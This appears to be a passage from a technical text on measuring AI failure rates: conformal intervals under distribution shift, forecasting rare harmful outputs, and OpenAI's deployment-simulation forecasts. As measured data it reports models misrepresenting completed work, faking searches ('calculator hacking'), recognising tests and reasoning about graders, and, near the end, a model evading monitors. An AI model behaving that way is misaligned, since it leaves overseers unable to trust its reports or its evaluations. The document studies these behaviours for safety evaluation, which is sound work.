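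With random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of values on every dataset. Under the hard shift, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. The researchers found no systematic difference in how these methods ranked, so choosing a better one would not have reliably solved the problem. Under the moderate shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 5 to 10 percentage points below the mean.

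The causes differed between methods. Intervals from decision trees stopped changing beyond the edge of the training data. Gaussian processes, which give wider intervals far from known points, sometimes reached full coverage with intervals twice as wide as the target's range. Tuning on the original data helped little, and the methods that gained most from it in validation were no more likely to improve under the hard shift (rank correlation 0.04).

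The twelfth method reweights the calibration data by estimated density ratios and gives no interval when too little relevant data remains. Its intervals had close to 95% coverage, but it gave none for 85% of points under the hard shift and for 98% on the five datasets that required extrapolation. It withheld intervals just as often with exact ratios, so estimation error was not the cause. On the concrete data, only 67% of its few intervals contained the true value. The method keeps its guarantee mainly by withholding intervals, which resembles the trade-off on CLINC, although these experiments involved predictions of physical quantities rather than chatbot responses.

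### Monitoring without labels

Labelling is expensive, so a developer may prefer to monitor quantities that don't require labels, such as the mix of inputs or the model's confidence. This works well for some covariate shifts. If the share of the bank's questions about disputed payments rises from one in seven to two in seven, a sample of 200 unlabelled questions would almost always reveal the change. It takes about 1,400 labelled responses to have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%.

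No such detector can find a conditional shift that leaves everything it observes unchanged. In the CLINC experiment, the researchers turned correct answers into errors without changing the requests or the confidence scores. A detector that uses only those quantities would keep raising alarms at its false-alarm rate, however long it ran. Lawal and colleagues report the same limit for the method that declines to answer. Its abstentions show that the inputs have moved away from the calibration data, but they don't show that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

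A change in confidence can also mislead. The estimator of Garg and colleagues sets a confidence threshold so that the share of evaluation inputs below it equals the error rate. Suppose a model that chooses between two answers is wrong 20% of the time, and the threshold is 60% at a temperature of 2. If the developer lowers the temperature to 0.5, the confidence of an input that was at 60% rises to 84%, and only inputs that were below about 53% stay under the threshold. The estimated error rate therefore falls well below 20%, although the model's top choices and its real error rate are the same.

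When a label-free detector raises an alarm, the developer has good reason to label a random sample from deployment. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the failure rate is unchanged, unless the developer has grounds to rule out a conditional shift.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

If a test of 1,000 prompts produces no failures, it shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful response, even if no sampled response is harmful. If 100,000 prompts each have only a 0.001% chance of causing a failure, there is still a 63% chance of at least one.

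Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and the largest value in a small test understates the largest in a big deployment. The researchers forecast it as follows:

1. Convert each prompt's probability to a score, u = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above u.
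3. Extend the line to the point where this share is 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in deployment.
4. Convert the score at that point back to a probability, pₙ, which is the forecast for the riskiest of the n prompts.

The straight line implies a power law,

−ln pₙ = C × n^(−k),

where the fitted line determines the constants C and k. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability above 0.034% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.25%. The values of −ln p are then 8 and 6, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by 0.75. The forecast is 1.1% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 3.4% for the riskiest of 100,000.

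Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

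The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. Larger evaluations gave more accurate forecasts, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of 10. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but can differ from the probability of a useful harmful answer in any wording.

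Part of the error comes from fitting a line to only ten points. If the tail has the assumed shape, the amounts by which the top ten scores exceed the threshold follow an exponential distribution, like the gaps between failures in the reliability example. The same pivot, 2λT, then gives an exact interval for the slope. If we treat the top 1% threshold as known, the 95% interval for the 3.4% forecast runs from 0.8% to 27%.

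That interval is valid for any slope, but only if the line is straight. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, allows three shapes for the tail under fairly general conditions. The straight line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution, and a sample may be too small for its top ten scores to be in the region where that shape applies. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that almost always defeats the model's safeguards. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing every such prompt, in which case its ten highest scores contain no information about them. Among 100,000 prompts in deployment, there is an 86% chance of at least one, and the true maximum is then close to 100% instead of 3.4%.

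The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial release could partly correct for a difference between the two, but not for changes over time. A cap on the density ratio can account for a limited shift. If no prompt is more than b times as common in deployment as in evaluation, the riskiest of n deployment prompts is no worse, in distribution, than the riskiest of b × n evaluation prompts. For b = 2, the forecast in the example rises only from 3.4% to 4.5%. No finite cap covers a kind of attack that had zero probability in the evaluation.

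## Forecast and realised failure rates in ChatGPT

A developer can test directly whether evaluation results carry over to deployment by forecasting a model's failure rates before release and comparing them with the rates measured in use. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made the forecasts by using a new model to replay past conversations and counting the failures.

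### Replaying past conversations

The method, called deployment simulation, starts from a random sample of conversations with the current model. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. A grader checks the reply for each kind of failure, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast. The evaluation distribution comes from recent real traffic instead of written test questions, so the mix of inputs should be close to that in deployment.

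The main test concerned GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not. They based the forecasts on replays of users' conversations with GPT-5.2 from December and January, and measured the outcomes in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March. GPT-5 Thinking labelled both sets.

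The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Both sets of conversations exclude business accounts, API use, chats with file attachments and users who do not share their data, so the comparison cannot show how well the forecasts would fit that traffic.

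### Tests passed and failed

Williams and colleagues also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave 60 forecasts in total. On a log scale, the correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some failures are more than 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 would have given 0.87.

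The researchers registered three hypotheses in advance.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The simulation forecasts rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 | Not supported: better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66) |
| It forecasts rates better than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests | Better in 6 of 9 categories and on average (p = 0.047) |
| No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies | The audit found none |

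The first result depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts, because the scoring rule gives common failures more influence. The simulation forecast 127 fabrications per 100,000 replies. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 268, and the realised rate was 322. The simulation would have scored better on average without this category, but dropping a category because its forecast was poor would not be a fair test.

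The second result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the researchers found and corrected an error after seeing the outcomes. The error had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were. The researchers therefore do not treat the result as confirmatory. The third result depends on the audit being able to find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have found one earlier behaviour, which was fairly common.

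Challenging Prompts are real conversations that OpenAI selected because earlier models had handled them badly. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content on 15.9% of the relevant prompts, about 400 times the rate of 0.038% among its replies in actual use. An exact interval for the first rate would therefore be useless for estimating the second, so the researchers used past releases to convert the test scores into forecasts of failure rates in use.

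The simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Among 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. In three of the six cases Challenging Prompts got wrong, it had found no extremist content from either the old or the new model, so it predicted no change.

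The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the realised rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

### How often the intervals contained the realised rate

Williams and colleagues do not report how often confidence intervals around their forecasts contained the realised rates. The count below is a separate calculation based on their published figures.

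It requires the number of failures in the simulation. The paper gives each forecast as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N the number of simulated replies, so a forecast stays above zero even when K is zero. The paper does not state N, but the simulation used about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, and the smallest forecasts are consistent with an N of about that size. For example, two failures in 200,000 replies give a forecast of about 1.3 per 100,000, the published figure for extremism.

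With N = 200,000, the exact 95% binomial interval contains the realised rate in 11 of the 20 categories. The table shows the other nine, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Forecast | 95% interval | Realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 29 to 46 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 6.5 to 16 | 32.1 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 79 to 106 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 4.6 |
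| Hate | 25.1 | 19 to 33 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 112 to 144 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.4 | 35.2 |
| Claims of real-world experience | 15.4 | 10 to 21 | 34.5 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 314 to 365 | 246.8 |

In two of the 11 successes, the realised rate was only just within the limits. The upper limit for sexual content involving minors was 12.4 and the realised rate was 12.3. The lower limit for misrepresenting completed work was 258.3 and the realised rate was 259.1.

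The realised rates also contain sampling error, since they come from a sample of 700,000. If sampling error were the only difference between forecast and outcome, about 18 of the 20 intervals should contain the realised rate. Nine did not, and in eight of those cases the realised rate was above the interval, which is the more dangerous direction.

A larger simulation would have left fewer intervals containing the realised rate, as the earlier formula for coverage under a shift predicts. With 2 million simulated replies and the same forecasts, only 3 of the 20 intervals would contain it.

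A more realistic interval would use the size of past forecast errors. By the rank rule of conformal prediction, an 80% interval based on these 20 errors would run from the forecast divided by 2.5 to the forecast multiplied by 2.5. A 95% interval would have to use the largest error, a factor of 21. Both intervals assume that the next error is exchangeable with these 20, which is doubtful because all 20 come from one release and one version of the simulation.

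### Testing for a change in the rate

Comparing a forecast interval with a realised rate ignores the sampling error in the latter. A conditional test, like the earlier comparison of two chatbots' weekly failures, accounts for both errors. If the simulation has n₁ replies, deployment has n₂ and the failure rates are equal, then given the total number of failures, the simulation's count is approximately binomial with probability

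n₁/(n₁ + n₂).

The common rate cancels, so here the probability is 200,000/900,000, or 2/9, whether the failure is common or rare.

For hateful content, the recovered counts are 50 failures in the simulation and 273 in deployment. If the rates were equal, we would expect 72 of the 323 failures to be in the simulation, and a difference this large in either direction would occur about 0.3% of the time. Inverting the test gives a 95% interval of 1.15 to 2.16 for the ratio of the realised rate to the simulated rate.

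For help with violent wrongdoing, the counts are 31 and 111. The expected number in the simulation is 31.6, so the test shows no sign of a change. The interval for the ratio is 0.68 to 1.6.

The test can detect a shift, but it gives no correction for the next release. The table shows the same two categories over three releases, again per 100,000 replies.

| Release | Hate: forecast | Hate: realised | Violent wrongdoing: forecast | Violent wrongdoing: realised |
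|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 20.2 | 38.0 | 14.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.6 | 17.8 | 6.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

If OpenAI had multiplied each forecast for hate by the previous release's ratio of realised to forecast rate, the forecasts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would both have been worse. The GPT-5.2 forecast would have risen from 27.6 to 52, when the realised rate was 17.8, and the GPT-5.4 forecast would have fallen from 25.1 to 16, when the realised rate was 39.0. An accurate forecast for one release does not guarantee accuracy for another either. The forecast for violent wrongdoing was almost perfect for GPT-5.4 but too low by a factor of four one release earlier.

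### Changed conversations and an unrealistic test setup

A forecast can fail because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. Let A be its failure rate on the GPT-5.2 conversations, B its rate on the replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and C its rate in ChatGPT. Then

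A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

The ratio A/B measures the effect of changing the conversations while keeping the test setup the same. B/C measures the effect of the test setup, since B and C both use conversations from GPT-5.4's own traffic.

The test setup caused most of the largest errors. If B had equalled C in every category, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For calculator hacking, the setup must therefore account for a factor of at least 8. The two effects can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not show that either was small.

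Importance weighting can correct A/B if the evaluator knows how the mix of conversations changed. B/C is a conditional shift. The replayed conversations already have the right mix, so every density ratio is 1 and weighting leaves B/C uncorrected.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. Tools are a more lasting problem because a model may search the web, edit files or send requests, and the results depend on things that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

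The researchers solve this by having a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on internal coding work by asking another model to tell real endings from simulated ones. At first, that model mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only network access.

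The simulation has since improved, but its forecasts remain hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the method experimental and reports that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares GPT-5.5's simulated and real failure rates on the same traffic. The median error from the test setup was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the outcomes because the simulation had changed too much.

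For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both would cancel. It used Fisher's exact test, which treats the total number of failures as fixed. Four changes were significant at the 10% level, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 30% in misrepresenting completed work. OpenAI did not correct for testing about 20 categories, so up to two changes would be expected to look significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

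The earlier data allow a rough check of this approach. In simulation, GPT-5.2 produced 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 produced 36.5. The realised rate for GPT-5.2 was 56.0, so scaling it by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. The realised rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4, so this forecast is much closer than the direct forecast of 36.5. But for sexual content, the same method gives 81.4, which is further from the realised rate of 110.2 than the direct forecast of 92.1 is. The method works only if the error from the test setup is the same for both models, and simulating more replies cannot establish that.

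### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. This too is a conditional shift.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each conventional test as evaluations, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

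A model that can recognise a test may not act on that knowledge, so the researchers also examined the model's written reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% and 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in ordinary use. It explicitly said it was in an alignment test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in ordinary use. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use.

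Newer models have made this harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% across several models in the original work. In separate tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Astra expressed such awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

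To see how much these figures could matter, suppose that a model recognises a share a of the test inputs as tests and never fails on those, but would fail on them at the average rate in deployment. The measured failure rate is then 1 − a times the true rate. The true rate is 1.11 times the measured rate if a is 9.6%, about twice as high if a is 51%, and 100 times as high if a is 99%. The correction would be larger if the model recognised mainly the inputs on which it would otherwise fail.

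In the coding simulation, the grader flagged serious misaligned behaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the two sets of flags were independent, the conditional test would give an interval of about 29% to 70% for the reduction. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the reduction was 57%. Such awareness therefore does not seem to explain the improvement, though this check cannot detect any that the models did not express.

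### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

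*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) covers five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between forecast and realised rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. Old conversations could still reveal a new failure. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, and it did so about as often on WildChat as in real use, even though the original conversations came from models that did not show this behaviour.

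In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with tools and longer tasks, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The collection lacks long tasks that use tools, and reweighting cannot add them.

Outsiders also cannot see the model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader recognise deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

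### Sampling live traffic

After release, the developer can avoid most of these problems by labelling a random sample of real replies. The sample comes from the deployment distribution, so the standard intervals apply without any assumption about how deployment relates to the evaluation. The number of labels needed depends on how rare the failure is and how precise the interval must be.

| Aim | True rate of 1 in 1,000 | True rate of 1 in 100,000 |
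|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 2,995 labels | 299,572 labels |
| 95% interval of about ±50% of the rate | 15,400 labels | 1.5 million labels |
| 95% interval of about ±20% of the rate | 96,000 labels | 9.6 million labels |

People cannot realistically label millions of replies, so a model has to label most of them. If 1 in 100,000 replies is a failure, the model's false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures.

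A developer will want to check the results as they arrive instead of waiting for a fixed number of labels, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one planned check. If the developer recalculates it at ten equally spaced points, it will exclude the true rate at least once about 19% of the time. With unlimited checks, it is certain to exclude the true rate eventually.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at the same time with probability at least 95%, however often the developer checks. One way to construct it uses the ratio

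M(p) = ∫ qˣ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ dq / [pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ],

where n is the number of labels so far, x is the number of failures and the integral runs over all rates q from 0 to 1. The ratio compares how well the candidate rate p explains the data with how well all possible rates do on average. It starts at 1. If p is the true rate, the expected value of the ratio after the next label equals its current value. Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, implies that such a ratio ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. The interval at any moment therefore contains every p for which M(p) is below 20.

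After 100 failures in 100,000 replies, this confidence sequence gives an interval of 0.060% to 0.155%, which is wider than the ordinary exact interval of 0.081% to 0.122%. But it lets the developer stop the release as soon as the lower limit exceeds an acceptable rate, with at most a 5% chance of ever doing so wrongly.

This construction assumes a constant failure rate, which is not realistic for ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, partly because OpenAI updates the model's instructions and other settings. Other confidence sequences cover the average rate so far, even if the rate changes. But an average over three months can hide a sharp rise in the past week, so the developer also needs to examine recent replies separately.

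Users encounter failures while the developer is still collecting labels. If the developer labels a random share f of all replies, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one failure once about 3/f failures have occurred, whatever the failure rate. Suppose a service produces 100 million replies a day and the developer labels 50,000 of them, or 1 in 2,000. The sample then reaches that 95% chance after about 6,000 failures, which takes less than an hour and a half at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and six days at 1 in 100,000.

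A gradual release reduces the number of failures. If the developer first gives the new model only 1% of the traffic but still labels 50,000 of the model's replies a day, or 1 in 20, about 60 failures occur instead of 6,000. The result applies to all users only if the first users resemble the rest.

Another option is to monitor all traffic instead of a sample. OpenAI automatically monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. This removes sampling error for that traffic, but the monitor can still make mistakes. Astra's reasoning also reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to. Even a perfect monitor can't prevent the harm from a failure such as deleting a customer's data unless it can block the action first.
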